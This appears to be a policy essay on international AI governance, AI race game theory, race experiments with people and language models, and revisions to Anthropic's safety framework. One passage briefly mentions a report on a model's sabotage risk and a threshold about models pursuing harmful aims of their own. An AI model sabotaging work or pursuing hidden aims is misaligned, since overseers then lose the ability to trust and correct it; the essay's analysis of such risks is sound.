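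Suppose the Netherlands threatened to stop ASML's exports unless OpenAI tested a model for another month. OpenAI depends on ASML only indirectly. It uses processors from companies such as Nvidia, which has them made by TSMC in Taiwan, and TSMC buys ASML's machines. The ban would first hurt TSMC, which has no control over OpenAI's tests. OpenAI could keep using the chips it already had, and the shortage might reach it long after it had released the model. Refusing to service machines already in use would hurt sooner, but it would still hurt the chipmaker first.

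The threat is also far larger than the demand. Stopping the supply of advanced chips would hurt phone makers, carmakers and hospitals around the world, including in the Netherlands. An American official could reasonably doubt that the Dutch government would accept that damage for the sake of a month of testing. Leicht agrees that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but calls using it "economically suicidal" and expects them to consider it only if AI had already left them desperate.

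Even a limited restriction can permanently weaken the country that imposes it. According to Liu, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, and South Korea responded by building up its own producers. The restriction had given South Korea a reason to end its dependence on Japan. Replacing ASML would take much longer than replacing a chemical, but a threat from the Netherlands would give the United States and Taiwan a strong reason to start.

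The United States could respond to a Dutch export ban on ASML's most advanced machines by stopping the supply of parts, because the machines contain a light source made in California. It has already persuaded the Netherlands to restrict ASML's sales to China, a case where a middle power used its position in the supply chain to serve an American aim.

A group of suppliers would be harder to replace or punish than one country. Leicht discusses a proposal from the safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI under which middle powers would jointly threaten the United States to restrain AI development. He thinks the two organisations are honest about how much pressure this would take, but that the plan is impossible to carry out because each member could gain a lot by leaving the group and making its own deal with Washington. South Korea, for instance, could sell more memory if its partners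 withheld theirs, and might be rewarded with better access to American models.

Liu prefers small coalitions in which countries contribute different parts and none can easily dominate. One example is photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips and draws on French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies. This seems more realistic than an embargo, since the partners gain from supplying each other. However, these companies are cooperating over a product, and a government would still have to turn that cooperation into a demand about safety and persuade its partners to join it.

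### Evaluators and treaty negotiators

Governments can also try to agree on safety norms without threatening anyone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is a group of public bodies that study how to test models. Its members include Kenya as well as much richer countries such as Britain. A shared method can help a small institute do more with a limited budget, and it makes it harder for a developer to dismiss a bad result as a quirk of one country's test.

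However, most members of such a network can only advise. Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of the jurisdictions they studied have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Membership also doesn't oblige developers to give a member's testers access to their models. Britain lost its early access to American models in September and regained it by lobbying Washington directly.

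The only binding international treaty on AI is the Framework Convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. It opened for signature in September 2024. The treaty requires states to deal with the risks of AI systems in general, but it does not mention loss of control or help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Schwab and colleagues therefore left it out of their data. Eight of the jurisdictions they studied negotiated or signed it, but this gave none of them a duty specific to general-purpose models.

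Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe took part in negotiating its AI treaty. Five were Latin American and the others were rich OECD members. No country from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland took part. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final. Latin American governments thus had a better chance to shape the treaty than their small part in building AI would suggest, while India, Indonesia and Nigeria could only accept or reject rules that others had written.

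### Pax Silica and the Chinese-led organisation

The newest forums have more to do with the rivalry between the United States and China. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, a group meant to compete with China over AI supply chains, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. Britain, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that announced it, according to Digital Policy Alert, and ten more signed in June 2026. Bean counts 24 countries, plus the EU and Taiwan, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The number may have grown since then, because Lithuania said in September that it planned to join, according to Daily Baltic's *Budrys* (2026).

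The *Pax Silica Declaration* covers minerals, chips, data centres, energy and investment. It lists frontier models among the technologies on which members should work together, but does not cover testing them or deciding when to release them. Members also promise to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. Such access would be valuable to a country worried about losing American models, but the promise does not guarantee it. Britain was already part of the group when the US government refused to exempt it from the June export-control order.

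Another statement from the June summit may even discourage safety rules. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to policies that favour growth over strict AI regulation. Bean counts 35 signatories. The statement cannot repeal a law, but a government that signed it and then required American developers to carry out expensive tests could expect the US government to remind it of its commitment. In this case, the forum might change how regulators act more than how developers do.

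In November the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive AI technology. It creates five working groups but no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It covers unauthorised transfer, so it could help safety if members worked on preventing the theft of model parameters. But its aim is to keep the technology from outsiders, and a company can secure a model well without testing whether it is safe to release.

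China has created a more formal body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries signed an agreement to found in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua, China's state news agency, lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan among the founders in *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation's stated aims include making AI "beneficial, safe and fair". China has legal authority over its own developers, so it could require the companies behind some of the world's most capable models to follow a standard the members agreed on. The report mentions no such standard, and China could regulate these companies without consulting the other members.

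In response, the State Department drafted a letter, seen by Reuters in August, warning the 35 signatories of the June statement that they could not belong to the US-led coalition if they also joined China's organisation. Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both, according to *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026). It is a potential source of critical minerals, so Washington has a reason to keep it in the coalition as well as a reason to object to its dual membership. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted observers who called the plan a futile gamble that might divide the world's AI industry.

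If Washington enforces this choice, states will find it harder to act as intermediaries. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India can gain influence because neither superpower can reliably verify the other's AI capabilities or promises. The models are too complex for anyone to explain fully, so regulators rely on audits, certificates and disclosure. A technically competent country that both sides trust could carry out these checks or translate between the two sides' rules. It could also delay its own commitments while it learned which side's technology and standards were likely to last.

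Tran gives middle powers a more active role than Leicht does, without requiring them to build a frontier model. But both superpowers would have to give the intermediary enough access to check their models. The White House tried to put its own tests ahead of those of a close ally, so it seems unlikely to let Singapore inspect American models on China's behalf. South Korea, Singapore and India also signed the San Francisco Declaration (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They may still cooperate with China on other matters, but Beijing now has more reason to doubt their neutrality.

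### Have these forums changed what developers do?

There is no clear case of Pax Silica, the Chinese-led organisation or the Council of Europe's convention leading a frontier developer to test a model differently or delay its release. The first two are newer and have had little time to cause such changes, and Pax Silica was not designed to. The convention places duties on states, so it would apply to developers only through national law.

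The network of evaluators is harder to judge, because a developer might adopt a better test after seeing a member use it and not say where the idea came from. Researchers could look for this by comparing the tests in developers' safety reports with those the institutes published earlier.

Voluntary agreements depend heavily on which companies join. A Canadian expert told Schwab and colleagues that Canada's voluntary AI code carries little weight because major frontier developers have not signed it. Two middle powers, Britain and South Korea, had more success at the summit they hosted in Seoul in May 2024, where they got sixteen companies to promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such frameworks, but Meta and Microsoft published their first ones in February 2025, within days of the deadline.

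The timing makes the Seoul promise a likely cause, although both companies may also have been preparing for the EU's rules. This case shows that middle powers can sometimes get developers to act without a law or a frontier model of their own. They had less influence over the content of the frameworks, because each company chose its own limits and the Seoul agreement set no penalty for changing them later.

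## What models and experiments say about AI races

According to Leicht, some safety advocates hesitate to support a European frontier developer because they fear adding another competitor to the race. Nobody can observe the same industry with and without the extra company, so researchers use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, and experiments in which people or language models play a simplified race. The findings depend heavily on the rules of the game, especially whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves.

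### A race with a visible leader

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model. In it, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

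A team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader is ahead of the second team by D and chooses safety s. The second team can win only if its own safety is below s − D. If it goes just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − D. If it holds back, the leader wins and the second team can expect s(1 − e). It therefore does better by undercutting the leader when:

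s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses s = D/e, or complete safety if D/e is more than 1. If the leader chose more safety than this, the second team would win by choosing less. The leader has no reason to choose less safety, because that would add risk when it is already winning. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. If the lead is 0.1, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. Less hostility between rivals lowers the risk, to 20 per cent if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.25.

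If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At full enmity the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or n/(n + 1). This is 67 per cent for two teams and 75 per cent for three.

The general formula in the paper gives the same figures and also shows how much they depend on the assumptions:

| Spread of capability | Enmity | Risk with two teams | Risk with three teams |
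|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 42% | 53% |
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 19% | 26% |

In the last row, teams differ so much in skill that cutting safety rarely changes who wins. Nobody knows which row is closest to the real industry, so the percentages don't forecast an actual disaster and are more useful for comparison. A third team raises the risk in every row, but three teams with moderate enmity are safer than two bitter rivals.

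### How far behind the new competitor is

The averages hide large differences between entrants. In the example below, the leader has a capability of 0.6, the second team has 0.4, and enmity is 0.5.

| Capability of the new team | Gap between the top two | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No new team | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 80% |
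| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 20% |

Adding a team with a capability of 0.2 changes nothing. It is 0.4 behind the leader, so even with no precautions it could only draw level. More generally, competition from the second team has already made the leader cut its safety to a level that no team less capable than the second would want to go below.

In this model, a team that catches up makes the race more dangerous, because the leader then has less room for precautions. The risk is highest when the newcomer barely takes the lead. But a newcomer far ahead of everyone else makes the race safer, because it has room to be careful. A subsidy that helps a weak developer survive therefore has a different effect from one that brings it level with the leader.

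These results assume that teams know each other's capabilities. If teams know neither their rivals' capabilities nor their own, the risk for two teams at full enmity falls from 67 to 50 per cent, because neither team knows when a rival is close enough to make it cut back on safety. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information can make a race more dangerous.

Extra competitors can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities spread from 0 to 5, the paper's formula gives a risk of 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. When capability matters less, adding teams again increases the risk.

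### When regulation helps and when it does harm

A developer makes many safety decisions over the years and can respond to its rivals. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. In each round, a team works safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c, while unsafe work is v times as fast. The teams share a market worth b in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish the last round also wins a large prize.

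With b = 4, c = 1 and v = 1.5, a team earns the following in each round:

| Team's choice | Rival's choice | Formula without detection | Payoff without detection | Payoff with 50% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Safe | Safe | b/2 − c | 1 | 1 |
| Safe | Unsafe | b/(v + 1) − c | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe | Safe | vb/(v + 1) | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | b/2 | 2 | 1.5 |

Without detection, a team gets a higher payoff in a round by working unsafely, whatever its rival does. The last column shows a simple form of regulation, in which a team caught working unsafely gets no payoff in that round. Working safely is then the better response to an unsafe rival.

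Unsafe work also risks disaster. A team that always works unsafely loses everything with probability p, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that risk. Han and colleagues then simulate a population of players who tend to copy whoever is earning more. Some players always work safely, some always work unsafely, and others begin safely and then repeat their rival's last move.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the income from the rounds. Two unsafe teams reach the prize 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, but each has a probability p of losing its winnings. The teams are better off if both work safely when p is above 33 per cent, because 1.5 × (1 − p) is then less than 1.

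However, a safe team that meets an unsafe one loses the whole prize. For this reason, the players settle on safe work only when p is above 1 − 1/(3v), or 78 per cent. Han and colleagues draw three conclusions about regulation in a short race:

- If the risk is below 33 per cent, requiring safe work does harm, because the teams gain more from speed than they lose in disasters.
- If it is between 33 and 78 per cent, regulation helps. The teams would all be better off working safely, but competition leads them to work unsafely.
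- If it is above 78 per cent, regulation is unnecessary because the teams choose safety themselves.

The middle range widens as more teams compete, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the prize. By the formula in the paper's supplement, the range's upper limit rises from 78 per cent with two teams to 88 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five, while the lower limit stays at 33 per cent.

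In a long race, the income teams earn each round matters more than the prize at the end. If nobody detects unsafe work, the teams are better off working safely only when the risk is above 50 per cent. But players who copy their rival's last move can keep a population working safely once the risk reaches about 25 per cent. When the risk is between about 25 and 50 per cent, the teams would earn more by being less careful, and Han and colleagues suggest that policy should encourage them to take more risks.

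This advice depends on how Han and colleagues measure welfare. They use the average payoff of the teams in the race, which leaves out everyone else's losses. Even when they let a disaster spread, it reaches only the other teams. A 30 per cent chance of disaster may be a good gamble for a company that can lose only its investment, but a terrible one for the public if the disaster is a pandemic. Including the public's losses would lower the 33 per cent limit, perhaps to almost nothing.

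The model is more useful for thinking about penalties. In the short race, neither limit depends on the chance of detection, because losing one round's income hardly matters to a team that expects an enormous prize. Similarly, a European fine of up to 3 per cent of turnover might deter a developer that expects years of ordinary sales, but it would do less to deter one that believes it is about to build a system worth more than all its current business. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw a model would hurt that second developer more than a fine would, if it needed the European market to collect the prize.

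### Rivals that can stop

The early models give rivals little chance of stopping together. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) traces a change in the literature to two 2025 papers, one by Katzke and Futerman and the other by Young. Both describe the race as a problem of trust, in which each side would prefer mutual restraint, but only if it could rely on the other.

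Roussel and colleagues consider two states that must each choose either to pause or to race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all economically relevant work. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on expert surveys. They rate how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning safely, so a rating of 2 means that it is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

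If the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for the cost. Both states race if the cost is below about 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do.

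If the states are less certain about the technology, a sprint is less likely to decide the winner, so they have less reason to race. Doubling the measure of uncertainty lowers the turning points to about 0.8 and 2.2. A smaller advantage for the winner also lowers them.

A clear lead has a more complicated effect than in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If one state has a lead of 0.2 and uncertainty is at its original low level, the leader pauses once the cost is above about 1.4, even if its rival races. The state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Between those costs, the leader pauses while its rival races.

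The model probably makes pausing look too easy. When both states pause, one still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. "Pause" is therefore more like perfectly safe development than like the superintelligence ban that the paper discusses. A real ban would also deny both states the benefits of superintelligence for as long as it lasted.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether two companies interested only in profit could slow down without government help. In their model, each company can change its speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible when the more capable company gets ahead of that research. A disaster ends both companies' profits. Until then, each earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

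The result depends on how dangerous it is to race. In one of the paper's examples, safety research advances at half the companies' top speed, and a company's own progress affects its profit twice as strongly as its rival's. If the rate of disaster while racing is below 0.5, the companies cannot sustain a permanent slowdown. If it is above 1, racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that at least one company would gain by changing course, but keeping pace with safety research is. Between 0.5 and 1, either pattern can last. (The rates are per unit of the model's own time, which does not correspond to years.)

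In the middle range, two companies can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. With a rate of 0.9, a company with a small lead over a rival that always races gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up. The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough to keep the leader racing. If the leader expected its rival to slow down after catching up, the leader would slow down too.

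If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader may race indefinitely, because letting safety catch up would mean giving up too much growth. The companies may therefore find it harder to agree on a slowdown later than they would now.

Secrecy has the opposite effect in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* from the one that Armstrong and colleagues found. A company that can hide a new model for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so in the middle range, the companies can sustain a slowdown only if the time a model can stay hidden is short enough. The results differ because of the timing of decisions. If teams choose their safety once, information about a close rival only increases the pressure on the leader, but if they can respond to each other, it also lets them detect cheating and answer it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a role for outside evaluators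 who report on models that companies have not yet released.

They contrast their approach with a May 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in which companies make a single decision and the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. The ability to respond to rivals seems to be the main reason some recent models give more hopeful results. It doesn't guarantee restraint, because a race remains stable under many of the same conditions.

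### People in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested a version of the repeated race on people. They recruited 471 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and included 338 in their main analysis. Participants played in pairs, each as a competing company.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps. Each round's payoffs were those in the table above without detection. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

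The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything earned in the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The rules imply the following average earnings over nine rounds, the expected length of a race:

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
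|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Participants chose Unsafe more than half the time even when two consistently unsafe players would have lost nearly everything. The researchers had planned to compare the 60 and 90 per cent groups, and found a negligible difference. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict unsafe play either. Players in the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added after seeing the early results, chose Unsafe somewhat more often, by about a third of a standard deviation.

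The rival's behaviour was a better predictor. After a rival chose Unsafe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. For someone who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, that is a rise to roughly 65–70 per cent. The effect was weaker and only borderline significant (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which allowed for lasting differences between pairs.

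The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In the fullest model, each additional step ahead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 per cent (p = 0.048). This estimate applies only after a round in which both players chose Safe, and it loses statistical significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.11). Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that their results on race position and rivals' behaviour came from exploratory analysis.

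The experiment also cannot show that competition made people choose Unsafe more often, because every participant had a competitor. Participants playing alone, with the same rewards for speed, might have chosen it just as often. Adding a group in which people play alone, and another in which three players compete, would test the advocates' fear more directly.

The rules may also explain much of the unsafe play. Against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds would win the whole prize. Even with a maximum risk of 90 per cent, that choice would carry only a 10 per cent chance of losing everything, and the player's expected payoff would be about 99 units instead of 59. Participants could reasonably have taken that gamble even if they did not fear falling behind.

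### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the researchers, so the study extends their earlier work and is not an independent check. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 per cent, and three Google Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

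These averages hide different patterns of play. Human participants varied widely, but most of the language models kept to a few patterns. The best predictor of a player's next choice was the rival's last move for people, the distance between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

The researchers also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 per cent of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of another competitor.

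It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues examined this most closely in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside their main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison might do better.

When the researchers told a model to act as a highly risk-tolerant executive instead of a very cautious one, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. The results are therefore weak evidence of how OpenAI or Google would behave as companies. They are more relevant to anyone who wants to use language models as cheap substitutes for people in race experiments, since a change of wording could produce almost any result.

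### How well the assumptions fit real developers

The steady profits in Fudenberg and Koh's work describe today's frontier AI market better than Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that one team wins and the race ends. Developers release one model after another, and a company in second place can still earn billions. The single-winner assumption would become more realistic if a developer could use its best model to speed up its own research so much that nobody could catch up.

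It is hard to tell how close the real race is in the sense these models require. The best American and Chinese AI systems scored almost the same in Stanford HAI's comparison, but the gap in test scores cannot be used as a value for D because it does not measure how much time either developer would save by skipping a safety test. Developers also keep new systems private for months before release, so their rivals may not know the true gap.

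Safety work can both slow a developer down and help it compete. Testing takes time, and safeguards can block harmless requests, but a model that follows instructions reliably is both safer and easier to sell. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that companies in many competitive industries still make safe products because customers avoid dangerous goods, courts make companies pay for harm, and regulators set minimum standards. Where these pressures work, a company that cuts back on safety may fall behind its competitors.

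They worry that these pressures may be too weak for advanced AI. This seems most likely where severe harms would fall on people outside the market. A bank can notice that a model makes mistakes in its accounts and switch to another supplier. It has much less reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon, and it would struggle to judge those tests. Competition could therefore improve everyday reliability while reducing work on rarer and more serious dangers.

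Askell and colleagues also identify five conditions that make developers more likely to cooperate on safety: they trust each other, gain a lot if all of them cooperate, lose little if they cooperate and another doesn't, gain little by not cooperating when others do, and all suffer if none of them cooperates. Several of these conditions appear in the formal models. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is possible because a disaster would hurt every developer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, restraint is easier when the winner gains a smaller advantage. Trust is harder to model, but outside evaluators could partly replace it by showing each company what the others are doing.

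Few of these models include a government that regulates developers. Roussel and colleagues model states as the players, but not how a state controls the companies within it. Han and colleagues come closest by modeling the detection of unsafe work, but their regulator cannot change the rules during the race, as the US government did with its export-control order in June 2026. Washington and Beijing could each impose the same safety rule on all their own developers at once. That would remove the advantage a developer gains over domestic rivals by breaking the rule, but the two governments would still have to worry about each other.

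A new developer from a third region could affect both the distance between the leaders and the relations among them. In the earlier example, an entrant that halved the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raised the risk from 60 to 80 per cent. If the entrant also shared its safety research and let outsiders check its work, its rivals might mind losing to it less. Enmity would have to halve to bring the risk back to 60 per cent.

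## How competition has changed developers' safety commitments

Only evidence from the companies can show whether developers have cut safety to compete, since mathematical models of a race can only show when they would gain by doing so. The easiest evidence to find is in the companies' safety frameworks, which they revise often, usually giving reasons. Those reasons may be unreliable, because a company that weakens a promise under commercial pressure would rather describe the new version as better designed.

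In no public case did a company loosen a safeguard soon after a rival's move without another likely cause. Such a case would be the clearest evidence that competition had weakened a safety commitment.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework that matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to protect it better against misuse and theft. The company also committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

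Anthropic's promise had an exception for competitors from the beginning. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then press the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that all the commitments were already conditional in principle.

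OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also included clauses in their safety frameworks that let safeguards depend on what rivals do. These clauses show that the companies anticipated competitive pressure, but only a case in which a company used its clause would show that it gave in to that pressure.

Anthropic loosened other parts of its policy before 2026, for reasons that may have had nothing to do with rivals. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six. In a history of the policy's versions, Anthropic (2026) explained that the longer interval would avoid rushed tests, and disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late. In May 2025, the same month it put its current security standard into effect, it decided that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model, arguing that the dangers in question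 did not depend on such thefts. Both changes saved work, which a company in a hurry would welcome, but Anthropic mentioned no competitor in explaining either one, so they are weak evidence that competition influenced the policy.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic had previously committed to security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, but version 3.0 makes this an industry-wide recommendation.

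The main reason was a collective action problem, in which every party would benefit from joint restraint but any party that restrains itself alone loses. If a careful developer stopped to improve its safeguards while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) repeats the argument but adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". The company therefore changed its policy in response to competition it expected.

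Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its February announcement:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.
- **Politics.** Governments had moved slowly on safety and were giving priority to growth and competitiveness.
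- **Difficulty.** One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND judged its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, to be "currently not possible".

A company with no rivals would still find biological tests hard to interpret and the best state hackers hard to stop. However, it could wait for better tests and security, while a company with close competitors would lose customers and staff if it waited. Competition may therefore have made these problems harder to handle without causing them.

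The timing suggests that an approaching obligation also contributed to the change. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in detail how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold but published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Version 3.0 then replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

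Version 3.0 is moderate evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. Anthropic named its rivals as a main reason for the change, which companies seldom do, but it gave no example of a rival's action that led to it. Anthropic's stated concern was the loss of safety research, but an outsider might suspect that it was more worried about losing revenue, and it would have written much the same document for either reason.

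### Was the old promise worth keeping?

Williams and Freund disliked version 3.0 at first but later came to think better of it. They consider three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors, which would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why and published more about its risks. They prefer the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They also point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

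Other readers lost trust in Anthropic because they had understood the promise as binding and the company had not corrected them. Some also argue that the original commitment was stronger than the company now suggests.

Williams and Freund share several of the critics' concerns. A pause would have been a credible warning of serious danger, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release would have much less effect. Many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without publishing the extra reports. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. It could have made more promises that did not depend on rivals, such as keeping a minimum number of safety staff.

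Even an unreliable promise has some value, because breaking it has consequences for the company. If Anthropic had released a model without adequate safeguards, outsiders could have pointed to its old commitment. Now they would have to argue that the company's explanation wasn't good enough, which is a harder case to make to the public.

The change had less effect on Anthropic's legal duties. The company handles laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 in a separate compliance framework, so it cannot remove a legal duty by revising the RSP. Regulation has this advantage wherever a developer is based. A rival's behaviour may give a company a reason to ask for a weaker law, but the company cannot change the law by itself. However, neither the EU's AI Act nor Senate Bill 53 contains anything as strict as the old promise to pause.

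### What Anthropic now promises about its rivals

On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4, which took effect in July, as its current policy. An appendix describes three situations in which competitors affect what the company must do.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
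| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it can |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

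A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also counts if AI's contribution to research has plausibly helped double the pace of progress, or if Anthropic expects it to. In the policy's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At twice the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

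The commitments in the table leave a large gap, because neither of the first two applies if a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. The second applies only if every relevant competitor has strong safety arguments, so a single competitor without them releases Anthropic from it. Anthropic made clear in version 3.1 that it may still delay a model, but it has not promised to.

This is close to Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leading developer can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. A new developer at the frontier could release Anthropic from the first commitment just by catching up. If it was also careless, it would release Anthropic from the second.

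Outside governments could affect these commitments without building a model, because Anthropic needs evidence about its competitors before it acts. If the AI Office or AISI published a convincing assessment that every other leading developer had strong safeguards, Anthropic would have to match them. In practice, most of the evidence would be confidential, and Anthropic would ultimately decide whether it was strong enough.

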